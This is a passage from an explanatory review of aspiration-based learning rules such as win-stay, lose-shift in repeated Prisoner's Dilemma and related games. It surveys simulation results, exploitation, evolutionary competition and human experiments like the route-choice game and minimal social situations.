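The aspiration rule gives more weight to evenly mixed groups, because noisy switching keeps the population close to half and half. If seven contributors are needed, such groups seldom have enough contributors for anyone to profit by holding back. The aspiration rule does worse in a group version of Chicken, where one contributor is enough and contributors share the cost. In a group of five, contributing becomes the more common action only if the benefit is more than 6.2 times the cost, compared with 2.3 times under imitation. In an ordinary public goods game, where every contribution costs the contributor more than it returns, contributing never becomes the more common action under either rule.

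Recent work strengthens the case for aspirations over imitation when players are unequal. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) proved that rules that only compare payoffs with other players' cap cooperation, and showed that aspiration rules can exceed that cap. They used public goods games in which some players contribute more than others. A player who copies a successful neighbour does not consider whether the same action would give a good payoff in their own circumstances. These results do not remove the limit of one half for equal players in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

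### Neighbours who copy each other

On a lattice, players keep the same neighbours, so the feedback between them partly returns. But many lattice models also change what dissatisfied players do. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012), satisfied players keep their action, while dissatisfied ones try to copy a neighbour. Copying requires information about what neighbours did and earned, which the pure aspiration rule does not use. The results are therefore evidence for a mixture of aspiration and imitation.

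Liu and colleagues found the most cooperation at intermediate aspiration levels. When players aspire to very little, nearly everyone is content and many defectors never change. When they aspire to too much, they are always dissatisfied and constantly copy others, and defection takes over, as it often does in models of pure imitation. At intermediate levels, cooperators with other cooperators around them are content, while defectors next to them are dissatisfied and copy them. Under favourable conditions, a block of four cooperators could spread across most of the lattice.

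This success depends on the aspiration level staying fixed. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2021), each player's level moved 1% of the way towards its latest payoff every round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, exploiting a cooperator earned 1.2, and the other two outcomes earned nothing. A player's payoff was its total from games with four neighbours. Half the players cooperated at first, and aspiration levels started at 1.6.

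Clusters of cooperators formed and grew for about 100 rounds. Players inside them earned 4 points a round, and their aspirations rose towards 4. A single defecting neighbour then cut a cooperator's payoff to 3, which no longer satisfied the cooperator, so it was liable to copy the defector. Its other neighbours became dissatisfied in turn, and defection spread across almost the entire lattice. Cooperation was certain to survive only if more than 99% of players cooperated at the start.

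Two players in a fixed pair can recover from such a shock when their aspirations move this slowly, because disappointed defectors try cooperation again. On the lattice, players copy their neighbours instead, so a dissatisfied defector whose neighbours all defect has no cooperator to copy. Copying helps cooperation spread at first, but it also prevents recovery from mutual defection.

A higher temptation could help cooperators survive. When the payoff for exploiting one cooperator was at least 1.6, more than a fifth of the players still cooperated at the end. At that payoff, a defector with one cooperating neighbour was satisfied and stopped switching between cooperation and defection. At lower temptations, such a player kept switching, which raised its neighbours' aspirations and then left those neighbours disappointed.

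### Fixed groups of more than two

In a fixed group, a player's defection can still hurt that player later, but the effect may first have to pass through several other players. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extended the model of Karandikar and colleagues, with its slowly moving aspirations and occasional trembles, to groups of any size.

*Volunteers in the Smart City* (Bennati, Dusparic and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule in simulations of traffic-data sharing and electric-car charging. With the paper's settings, a player one point short of its aspiration level has a 5% chance of choosing a new action at random. The aspiration level would take about 7,000 rounds to move halfway towards a steady payoff.

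Chasparis and colleagues proved that players spend nearly all their time at the best outcomes if aspirations move slowly enough and the game meets three conditions:

- The best outcomes pay every player at least as much as any other outcome.
- At any other outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, some player can gain by changing its action without hurting anyone else.
- At any inferior equilibrium, one player's change can hurt both itself and a second player, whose change can then hurt a third, and so on through the group.

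Under the third condition, one player's random experiment can spread dissatisfaction until everyone is ready to try something else, which gives the group a chance to find a better outcome. Chasparis and colleagues also proved a fairness result for symmetric games of this kind. For example, users who share a radio channel get the rewarding role equally often in the long run.

The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the first condition, because exploiting a cooperator pays 4 and mutual cooperation only 3. The theorem therefore covers many players but not the hardest dilemma. Chasparis and colleagues describe a related algorithm that applies to almost all games. Each player remembers its most recent satisfactory action and uses the payoff from that action as its aspiration level. Like the two-player theorems, their result concerns the long run, when the group favours the outcomes with the highest total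 payoff. In the running game, that outcome is mutual cooperation, which pays 6 points in total.

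## Can these learners withstand exploitation?

A win-stay, lose-shift player with a fixed aspiration level of 2 never learns to stop cooperating with a partner who always defects. It cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, then switches back because 1 is also below its aspiration level. It averages 0.5 points a round, half what it could guarantee by always defecting. The defector alternates between 4 and 1, averaging 2.5.

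Yet the defector would have earned more by cooperating, since mutual cooperation pays 3 every round. No partner can average more than that against this player in the long run. After a partner takes 4, the player defects until the partner has defected with it once, so each 4 comes with at least one payoff of 1. Exploitation hurts the victim badly, but it doesn't pay the exploiter as long as

R > (T + P)/2.

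In the running game, T would have to exceed 5 before permanent defection paid better than cooperation.

A Bush-Mosteller player with the same aspiration level does only slightly better against a permanent defector. The upward and downward pushes on its probability of cooperating, p, cancel out when (1 − p)² = 2p², which gives p ≈ 0.41. This is slightly above the 0.37 at which two such players balance before they escape into mutual cooperation.

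Exploitation ends if the victim's aspiration level can move, because the level falls until the victim is satisfied with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. A player that starts with a level of 2 and always switches when disappointed cooperates six times with a permanent defector if its habituation rate is 0.1, and 55 times if the rate is 0.01. So although slow adjustment protects cooperation between two learners, it also lets a defector exploit either of them for longer.

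### Mistakes and unconditional cooperators

Win-stay, lose-shift does much better against a copy of itself. The table shows what happens when player X defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, with X's move listed first.

| Round | Both use win-stay, lose-shift | Both use tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (X's mistake) | Defect, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| 2 | Both defect | Cooperate, defect |
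| 3 | Both cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| 4 | Both cooperate | Cooperate, defect |

The first pair recovers after one round of mutual defection. X loses one point because of the mistake, and its partner loses five. Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn until another mistake happens, which may just as easily lead them into mutual defection as back to cooperation. Over a long game with rare mistakes, they average only 2 points each per round.

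Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) note in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that the rule corrects errors only when both players move at the same time, not when they take turns.

The rule's second advantage, according to *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. A player that defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates gets a payoff of 4, is content and keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population and attracting defectors.

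### When the rule spreads

Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of players who cooperated with various probabilities, under mutation and selection, and were surprised by how well win-stay, lose-shift did. Imhof and colleagues later calculated the outcome for a population with only four rules. Individuals reproduce one at a time, with a chance that depends on their payoff, and their offspring occasionally adopt a different rule at random. The average payoffs in the running game, when games are long and mistakes are rare, are as follows.

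| Payoff to | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

If the population contains only tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors, tit for tat wins. Adding unconditional cooperators reverses the result. The cooperators get 3 from tit-for-tat players, who get only 2 from each other, so the cooperators take over, and defectors then exploit them.

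Permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift each earn more than the other when they are common enough. In the running game, win-stay, lose-shift earns more only when more than half the population uses it. Imhof and colleagues proved that it beats permanent defection under weak selection if the benefit of a cooperative act is more than three times its cost. Under strong selection, the benefit has to be about 3.6 times the cost. The ratio in the running game is exactly 3, so it just misses the threshold for weak selection.

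A ratio above 2 is enough when the population includes tit for tat. Tit for tat does no worse than defectors when playing defectors and better when playing tit for tat, so it can displace them. Win-stay, lose-shift can then displace tit for tat in the same way. Imhof and colleagues call tit for tat a catalyst for cooperation because it makes the change possible but never wins in the end.

The winner also depends on which rules compete. In calculations by Imhof and colleagues for 10,000 individuals with a ratio of 2, permanent defectors made up 92% of the long-run population. When they added a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten, it made up 67% and defectors 30%. At a ratio of 3, win-stay, lose-shift made up almost the whole population with or without generous tit for tat.

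*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) widened the competition to all 16 rules that give a definite response to each outcome of the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift was still the most common rule when cooperating reduced a player's payoff by a small amount, but its share was only 26.0%, compared with 10.9% for permanent defection. When the reduction was large enough, permanent defectors could invade a population using win-stay, lose-shift.

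### How learning can lead to the right aspiration level

These calculations take the aspiration level as given. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2011) asked whether selection would produce a suitable one. They first divided players with fixed aspiration levels into five types, according to where the level lies among the four payoffs. The table applies these types to the running game, again for long games with rare mistakes.

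| Aspiration level | Switches after a payoff of | Average against its own type |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 0, 1 or 3 | 2 |
| Above 4 | Any | 2 |

Only the middle type, Pavlov, keeps cooperating with itself, because players with lower aspiration levels accept mutual defection and those with higher levels reject mutual cooperation. Players with a level below 0 also repeat their mistakes, so they move through all four outcomes over time.

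A player with an aspiration level between 3 and 4 can exploit Pavlov, though. The two repeat a three-round cycle in which Pavlov gets 3, 0 and 1 and the exploiter gets 3, 4 and 1. But the exploiter averages only 2.67, so it cannot spread in a population of Pavlov players, who get 3 from each other.

A population with aspiration levels between S and P can prevent Pavlov players from spreading if 3P > R + 2S. In the running game, the two sides of this inequality are equal, so a few Pavlov players would do no worse than the others and could spread by cooperating among themselves. Tanabe and Masuda used payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, which meet the condition. Their analysis implied that, without learning, selection could raise a low aspiration level only to about P.

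They then let aspiration levels move during play, using the decisive learners of Masuda and Nakamura. Players inherited a starting level and a habituation rate, but not what they had learned. Each of the 500 players played 200 rounds against every other player, began by defecting, and made mistakes 2% of the time. At the start, nobody's level moved and every payoff was satisfactory.

Learners can leave mutual defection after one mistake. Suppose two learners have a habituation rate of 0.1 in the running game, and both aspiration levels have settled at 1 when X cooperates by accident.

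| Round | X | Y | X's new level | Y's new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1.38 | 1.32 |

Y's payoff of 4 in round 1 makes mutual defection disappointing, so Y tries cooperation in round 3. That gives X a 4 as well. By round 4 both want more than 1, and they switch together. This works if

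(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)²,

where h is the habituation rate. The limit is about 0.42 in the running game and 0.18 in the game that Tanabe and Masuda simulated. Above it, Y's failed attempt in round 3 pulls its level back below P.

In the simulations, habituation rates rose first, because learners who met each other ended up cooperating. The average rate passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations. Starting levels then rose slowly, since players with a higher start cooperated sooner, and the average passed P after about 376,000 generations. Players who started above P cooperated from the second round and quickly took over. They no longer needed to learn, and when Tanabe and Masuda penalised learning, the habituation rate fell again. In this process, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, learning helps a population reach a behaviour that later becomes inborn.

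The route depends on a moderate number of mistakes. Without mistakes, players with low aspirations never leave mutual defection, and at a mistake rate of 10%, Pavlov could no longer keep out players with slightly lower aspiration levels. The averages come from only five runs per setting, and in one setting a run had not completed this route after two million generations. Every player also followed a version of the same aspiration rule, so the simulations don't show how these learners would cope with tit for tat or a specialised exploiter.

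### Giving defectors less

Hauert and Stenull designed a player, Adaptor, that loses less to permanent defectors. It keeps a running score instead of an aspiration level. The score starts at zero, and each payoff changes it by a fixed amount. Adaptor cooperates while the score is between −1 and 1. They used simulated evolution to set the amounts, once for games averaging 10 rounds and once for games averaging 1,000.

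In the short-game version, mutual cooperation leaves the score unchanged. Being exploited lowers it by just over 1, exploiting a cooperator raises it by just under 1, and mutual defection lowers it by 0.64. Being exploited once is therefore enough to make Adaptor defect, and each mutual defection after that moves the score further from the range in which it cooperates.

Two Adaptors can still repair a mistake. The one that defected by accident has a score just under 1 and cooperates in the next round, while its victim defects. The victim gets 4 and the other player gets 0, which brings both scores back to almost zero. Both then cooperate without having gone through mutual defection.

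With payoffs equivalent to the running game and mistakes 1% of the time, the average payoffs were as follows.

| Player and game length | Own type | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor, 10 rounds | 2.97 | 0.92 | 2.99 |
| Pavlov, 10 rounds | 2.95 | 0.50 | 3.10 |
| Adaptor, 1,000 rounds | 2.90 | 0.70 | 3.91 |
| Pavlov, 1,000 rounds | 2.94 | 0.53 | 3.46 |

The long-game version cooperates with a permanent defector about every third round. It also exploits Pavlov, earning 2.53 while Pavlov gets 0.76. Adaptor took over populations of players who remember one round, and then resisted newcomers that made up to 44% of the population in short games and 38% in long ones.

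Part of this success comes from tuning the four amounts to a particular game length. In games of more than about 500 rounds, unlucky mistakes can leave two short-game Adaptors defecting against each other indefinitely. This is because a rule that permanently stops cooperating with defectors also stops cooperating with partners who only seemed to be defectors. Wakano and Yamamura (2001) also tried to improve on Pavlov with a simple learning strategy, which Imhof and colleagues group with the longer-memory versions of win-stay, lose-shift.

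### Is satisficing a kind of selfish learning?

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reached a discouraging conclusion about learners who care only about their own payoff. Their selfish learner follows a rule for responding to the last round. It occasionally considers a slightly different rule and adopts it only if it would earn more against the partner's current rule.

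In a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, two selfish learners settled on mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. Most of the rest ended in mutual defection, and pairs that began by always defecting never stopped. The rival learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earn about the same, and to narrow the gap when they don't. A selfish learner paired with this rival usually ended up cooperating.

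McAvoy and colleagues then let selection act on the learning rules. Selection favoured selfish learning if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their behaviour. With more than about 60 chances, the rival rule did better whatever the mix of learners.

McAvoy and colleagues mention aspiration-based learning in their introduction, but a satisficer is not a selfish learner in their sense. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 tries cooperating after mutual defection even if this lowers its payoff, a change a selfish learner would reject. It also stops searching once it gets a payoff of 3. The 6% figure therefore does not apply to satisficers, although one whose level has sunk to 1 is just as stuck in mutual defection.

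McAvoy and colleagues' evolutionary test is still fair for satisficers, who would also have to compete with selfish learners. In the running game, a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate with Pavlov, since mutual cooperation earns 3 and permanent defection earns 2.5. In the game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, that reason disappears because both earn an average of 1. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning mainly with their own rival rule, so it remains open how satisficers would do against selfish learners.

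### Unequal partners

When the benefits of cooperation are unequal, a player can get more by exploiting the other than by cooperating, even if cooperation benefits both. Suppose that Y's gifts are still worth three points to X, but X's gifts are worth only 1.5 to Y. Mutual cooperation then gives X 3 and Y 1.5, and mutual defection gives each of them 1. If X uses win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 2, Y can defect permanently and alternate between 2.5 when X cooperates and 1 when X defects. Y then averages 1.75, more than the 1.5 from mutual cooperation, so X's defections don't lower Y's payoff enough to deter exploitation.

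In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024) modelled repeated games between players who differ in endowment and productivity. They compared players who look for strategies that satisfy their aspirations with players who follow payoff-driven rules, which require knowing other players' strategies. The aspiration-driven players cooperated more over a wide range of inequality. High aspirations helped when the more productive player also had the larger endowment.

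This agrees with Foster and colleagues' finding that aspiration rules have an advantage over rules that compare payoffs between players. But it is a comparison between ways of learning, and does not mean that inequality itself helps. In the two-player experiments in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, groups with unequal endowments tended to cooperate less, except when the more productive participant had the larger endowment and the reward grew roughly in proportion to contributions.

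## Do people learn to cooperate in this way?

People can learn to cooperate from their past payoffs, even when they do not know that anyone else is involved. There is less evidence that they come to cooperate because they are dissatisfied with their payoffs, as aspiration learners do. People tend to repeat choices that have paid well, but after a bad payoff they may be about as likely to stay as to switch. In larger groups, they often behave like learners whose aspiration level is too low for mutual defection to disappoint them.

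### Taking turns on the freeway

Helbing and colleagues built their averaging rule to explain how 24 pairs of people played the route game, in which two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. The experimenters told participants that sharing the freeway would earn them 0 points, and that splitting up would give the best average, 100 points, but would leave the side-road driver worse off. They added that everyone could average 100 points a round through "variable, situation-dependent decisions", but didn't say which decisions these were. A player who averaged 100 points over all 300 rounds earned only 3 euros.

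In 17 of the 24 pairs, the players began taking turns and kept doing so, but usually only after many rounds. Payoffs clustered around 0 in the first 50 rounds because most players kept to the freeway, while many players averaged 100 in the last 50. In one pair that Helbing and colleagues describe in detail, steady turn-taking began only after about 220 rounds. These players had to learn to give up the freeway after having it to themselves. They hardly ever did so at first but always did by the end.

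A driver who moves to the side road loses 100 points and gives the other driver 300, so the driver who moves comes out ahead only if the other later does the same. In one of the seven pairs that failed to learn to take turns, one player hardly ever changed routes and earned more than the partner, who changed more often. In another pair, which did learn to take turns, one player sometimes kept the freeway out of turn, but the partner kept alternating and did not retaliate.

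### Waiting for a lucky swap

Most players discovered turn-taking by accident, when one happened to leave the freeway just as the other returned to it. Helbing and colleagues derived a formula for how long this takes. Let r be the share of rounds in which a player changes routes before lasting cooperation begins. If N players change routes independently of one another, the average wait for the first swap is

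T = 2^N × [(N/2)!]² / N! × 1 / (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N)

For two players, this reduces to 2/(r₁ × r₂). Both change routes in the same round with probability r₁ × r₂, and in half of those cases they move in opposite directions. With four players, two must move each way, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations.

| Players | Switching rate | Average wait for the first swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.35 each | 16 rounds |
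| Two | 0.2 each | 50 rounds |
| Two | 0.2 and 0.02 | 500 rounds |
| Four | 0.35 each | 178 rounds |
| Four | 0.2 each | about 1,670 rounds |

One stubborn player can therefore keep a pair from cooperating within 300 rounds, however willing the other is to experiment. The formula also helps explain why inexperienced groups of four rarely learned to take turns in that time. Participants who received the hint about variable decisions changed routes 75% more often than those in control experiments. If both players' rates rise by that much, say from 0.2 to 0.35, the wait falls to about a third of its previous length.

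The formula gives only a lower limit for when lasting cooperation starts, because the first swap often doesn't lead to it. The curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to the 17 successful pairs implies that half of them needed more than about seven swaps, compared with five in the simulations. About a tenth needed more than 20, twice as many as in the simulations. At a switching rate of 0.2, even seven swaps would take 350 rounds, so many of the successful players must have changed routes at a higher rate.

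### Which players succeeded

Helbing and colleagues measured two habits to find out what distinguished the successful pairs. One was how much more often a player changed routes after losing points than after gaining them. A win-stay, lose-shift player with an aspiration level of 0 would score high, and most participants scored slightly above 0. But the score did little to predict which pairs would succeed.

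The other habit was changing routes after a payoff of exactly zero, which meant that both players had taken the freeway. Pairs who did this often were much more likely to end up taking turns. This agrees with the aspiration account, in which players leave a poor but stable outcome only if it falls short of what they want. However, most pairs spent their early rounds sharing the freeway, so the players who often changed routes after a zero were mostly those who changed routes often in general. The waiting-time formula already implies that such players will succeed sooner, whether they switch out of disappointment, out of curiosity or as a deliberate offer.

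Even if the participants were disappointed, their standard may not have come from experience. They knew from the instructions that they could average 100 points, so they could have been dissatisfied with 0 before they had ever earned more.

The participants also seem to have learned the general idea of taking turns, not just a set of responses. When two pairs who had learned to take turns were put together in a four-player game, they always cooperated quickly. An agent following the averaging rule stores a response for each situation it has met, so it would have none for the new situations in a four-player game.

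### Cooperating without knowing about the partner

Minimal social situations leave much less room for deliberate offers. Players know which choices they have but not how their payoffs arise, and in the strict version they do not know that another player exists. The usual form is mutual fate control, in which each player has two buttons and only one of them rewards the other player. A player's choice does not affect their own payoff in that round.

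In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues describe this game as a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two higher payoffs count as one and the two lower payoffs as another. A player with an aspiration level of 2 sees the running game the same way, because 3 and 4 are good enough and 0 and 1 are not. Two strict win-stay, lose-shift players would therefore reach mutual cooperation by the third round in either game. But people face no temptation to defect in mutual fate control, because cooperating doesn't lower their own payoff. Their success in that game is evidence that they learn from past payoffs, but not that such learning can overcome the temptation to defect.

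The psychologist Joseph Sidowski and colleagues began these experiments in the 1950s. They seated two people in separate rooms and attached electrodes to their hands. Each person had one button that gave the other a point and one that gave the other a painful shock, but neither knew about this connection. Later researchers replaced the shocks with lost points. Colman and colleagues report that after 200 rounds, players typically cooperated in about 75% of their choices.

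*Learning under minimal information* (Mitropoulos, 2000) describes weaknesses in these early results. In the first experiments, people could press the buttons whenever they liked, and some did so several hundred times in five minutes while an experimenter copied down four running totals every 30 seconds. Mitropoulos also doubts that the participants remained unaware of each other, since the timing of the responses could have revealed that another person was involved. Most of the later experiments paid in points that had no cash value.

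Colman and colleagues corrected much of this. They had 85 students press one of two keys 200 times, earning 5 pence or nothing each time. Random delays hid the fact that the computers were waiting for other people, and nobody guessed in a questionnaire afterwards that other players had been involved. In the ten pairs, cooperative choices rose from 57% in the first 50 rounds to 67% in the last 50. The rise was not statistically significant in a standard comparison of the four blocks of rounds, but it was in a more sensitive analysis of the whole series. So the pairs learned to cooperate to some extent, but slowly and far from completely.

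Giving people more information did not reliably help. In a second experiment, pairs who knew that their computers were linked reached only 60% by the end. When Colman and colleagues let players talk every ten rounds and raised the reward to 50 pence, pairs reached 80% within 50 rounds. Two of the five groups of three in that experiment suddenly began to cooperate perfectly after hearing that their payoffs were connected, apparently because they had worked out the answer rather than learned it gradually.

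### Why larger groups failed

The larger groups provide a sharper test of win-stay, lose-shift. Colman and colleagues arranged the players in a ring, so that each player's choice determined the payoff of the next. Strict win-stay, lose-shift players should then learn to cooperate in groups of two, four or eight. A group of three can succeed only if all its members make the same first choice. But people in groups of four showed no clear rise in cooperation over the rounds, even when a good round paid £1 and a bad one cost 50 pence.

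Colman and colleagues suggest that people follow the rule but make many errors. In their simulation, players initially broke the rule 20% of the time after a reward and 50% of the time after no reward, and both rates halved every 200 rounds. The table compares the shares of cooperative choices in the simulation with those in the first experiment.

| Rounds | Pairs | Simulated pairs | Groups of four | Simulated groups of four |
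|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 57% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 51–100 | 59% | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| 101–150 | 65% | 62% | 51% | 50% |
| 151–200 | 67% | 67% | 50% | 51% |

Errors hurt larger groups more because they take more steps to recover. After one mistaken defection, a pair needs two rounds to return to mutual cooperation and a group of four needs four, with everyone following the rule throughout. At the initial error rates, the chance of recovering by this direct route is 1 in 10 for a pair and about 1 in 2,400 for a group of four.

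The simulation matches the overall results well but describes individual choices less accurately. By the last 50 rounds, its error rate after no reward has fallen to about 27%. The participants' rate stayed between 45% and 56% in every block and every group size, with no clear trend. Throughout the game, they behaved as if they chose at random after a loss.

In pairs, their error rate after a reward did fall, from 29% to 16%. But if everyone had made errors at the last block's average rates, pairs would have cooperated only about 54% of the time, and they actually cooperated 67% of the time. Pairs probably differed widely from these averages, with some settling into cooperation while others kept searching.

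### Staying after a win, shifting after a loss

Two players who always repeat a rewarded choice can find cooperation even if they choose at random after a loss. In mutual fate control, such players would need eight rounds on average to get from mutual defection to lasting cooperation. The slow learning in the experiments is therefore good evidence for "win-stay" but provides little evidence for or against "lose-shift". Mitropoulos reports that a 1962 experiment had already found strong support for "win-stay" and none for "lose-shift".

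The same experiment gave better evidence that players followed something like the whole rule. They learned to cooperate when they chose at the same time but not when they took turns. Strict win-stay, lose-shift players would show the same difference, because when they take turns they cycle and never reach mutual cooperation unless they start there.

In Mitropoulos's experiment, players knew that they were in a two-person game and earned money according to their payoffs. The results supported neither win-stay, lose-shift nor Roth and Erev's learning rule, which in simulations led at most a third of pairs to full cooperation. Mitropoulos concludes that people used patterns of choices to search for a solution, and that this complex thinking kept them from doing as well as they would have with a simple rule.

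People who know the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma seem to follow win-stay, lose-shift more closely. *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996) classified 70% of its participants as Pavlovian and the other 30% as similar to generous tit for tat. According to the textbook *Frozen Evolution*, the participants were 58 first-year biology students who played for money. They kept to the same type of strategy whether they moved at the same time or in turn, and cooperation was common in both versions. The Pavlovian players did better when moves were simultaneous, as theory predicts, and the others did better when players moved in turn.

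But the Pavlovian players did not follow the rule strictly. A strict Pavlov player cooperates with a permanent defector every second round, and these players lost less to defectors than such a player would. They also exploited cooperators more readily. A falling aspiration level could explain the smaller losses, because a player who has come to expect little is content with mutual defection. Remembering what the partner did could also explain them, and Frozen Evolution notes that the students used information from several earlier rounds.

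The evidence for dividing players into two types is also limited. Pavlov and tit for tat differ only after a player has defected, so where cooperation is common, players rarely show which of the two they follow.

### Moody cooperation in groups

Researchers studying groups have mostly asked how a person's choice depends on what the others did in the last round. Conditional cooperation means cooperating more when more of the others cooperated in that round. In moody conditional cooperation, people do this only, or mainly, if they cooperated themselves. After defecting, they respond little to the others' choices, or even cooperate slightly less when more of the others cooperated.

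*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) reproduced both patterns, which look like reciprocity, with learners that cannot see what anyone else does. In the simulations, 100 Bush-Mosteller learners on a grid played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Each learner made the same move against all four and received the average payoff. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and learners made the opposite of their intended move 20% of the time. The stimulus followed Masuda and Nakamura's tanh formula, with a fixed aspiration level.

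The table shows why this works for a learner with an aspiration level of 0.5 and a reaction strength (β) of 0.4. Before receiving its payoff, the learner intends to cooperate with probability 0.3. The chances of cooperating next take mistakes into account.

| Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff after cooperating | Chance of cooperating next | Payoff after defecting | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
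| 0 | 0 | 34% | 1 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 42% | 2 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 54% | 3 | 24% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 63% | 4 | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 70% | 5 | 21% |

When a learner's neighbours cooperate, its payoff rises whatever it does, so it becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken. A learner that cooperated becomes more likely to cooperate again. If it defected, its probability of cooperating falls only slightly, because it is already low. To an observer, the learner seems to return its neighbours' cooperation when it has just cooperated itself.

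The patterns appeared reliably only when the aspiration level was between S and P and learners reacted strongly enough to their payoffs. They disappeared at a level of 2, which lies between P and R. At that level, a learner that defects among defectors gets 1, which is below its aspiration level, so it becomes more likely to cooperate. A learner that cooperates among defectors gets 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate again. Learners among defectors therefore cooperate more after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people did in the experiments.

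This is a serious problem for stochastic collusion as an account of how people behave in groups. In that account, two players escape mutual defection because it disappoints them, but these data suggest that it did not disappoint people enough to make them try cooperating. An earlier learning model by Cimini and Sánchez had produced moody behaviour with aspiration levels between P and R. Ezaki and colleagues object that this model had moodiness built in, since its players adjusted a rule for responding to their neighbours and almost any version of that rule was moody.

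Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations protect people from exploitation. A learner with an aspiration level between S and P stops cooperating after being exploited and is then satisfied with mutual defection, so a permanent defector cannot keep exploiting it. This protection could matter because between 2.5% and 33% of participants in repeated public goods experiments never contribute. Replacing up to half the learners with permanent defectors barely changed the patterns among the remaining learners.

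People's aspirations may not be as low when they deal with one partner. Someone with four neighbours cannot respond to one without affecting the other three, and a single attempt to cooperate is much less likely to be matched by all four than by a lone partner.

### Fitting the models to people's choices

*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on 200 Japanese students. The students played in groups of four for 20 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Half kept the same partners and half got new ones every round. Each student played both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, which yielded 4,000 decisions per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating meant giving up 15 yen so that each of the three others received 10.

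Cooperation declined in both games, though it remained higher among fixed partners. In fixed groups playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, students cooperated more when more of the others had cooperated, and when they themselves had. Unlike in earlier experiments, even students who had just defected responded to the others' cooperation. When partners changed every round, students hardly responded to what others had done in the last round.

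Horita and colleagues fitted four models to these choices. Two predicted a student's choice from the last round alone, one using only the others' cooperation and the other also using the student's own action. The other two were the Bush-Mosteller rule and a version of the Roth-Erev rule. The table gives each model's score on a standard measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, but scores can only be compared within a column.

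| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed partners | Prisoner's Dilemma, new partners | Public goods, fixed partners | Public goods, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth-Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

The learning models did best in three of the four columns, and the moody model did best in the public goods game with fixed partners. The models' errors were similar in size on average, so Horita and colleagues conclude that the learning models describe the data roughly as well as moody conditional cooperation does. That is impressive because the learning models use only a player's own actions and payoffs, even though the students could see what everyone in their group had done and earned.

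The fitted aspiration level is harder to reconcile with the theory. In both games it was below the lowest possible payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma was the 10 yen that a lone cooperator received. Every payoff was therefore satisfactory and made the student more likely to repeat the last action. On the scale of the running game, the level would be below 0. Ezaki and colleagues needed a level between 0 and 1, and two players need one between 1 and 3 to escape from mutual defection into lasting cooperation. The fit is evidence for a kind of reinforcement learning, but against the theory's explanation of how cooperation begins.

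### What a good fit leaves open

The learning models may also have fitted well because people differ in their habits. Suppose that half of all players cooperate 90% of the time, the other half cooperate 10% of the time, and all of them ignore payoffs. A player who has just cooperated is probably from the cooperative half, and the chance that they cooperate again is 82%. After three cooperative moves in a row, it is 90%. A model that uses each player's past actions would predict these choices better than one that uses only the last round, even though the players learn nothing from their payoffs.

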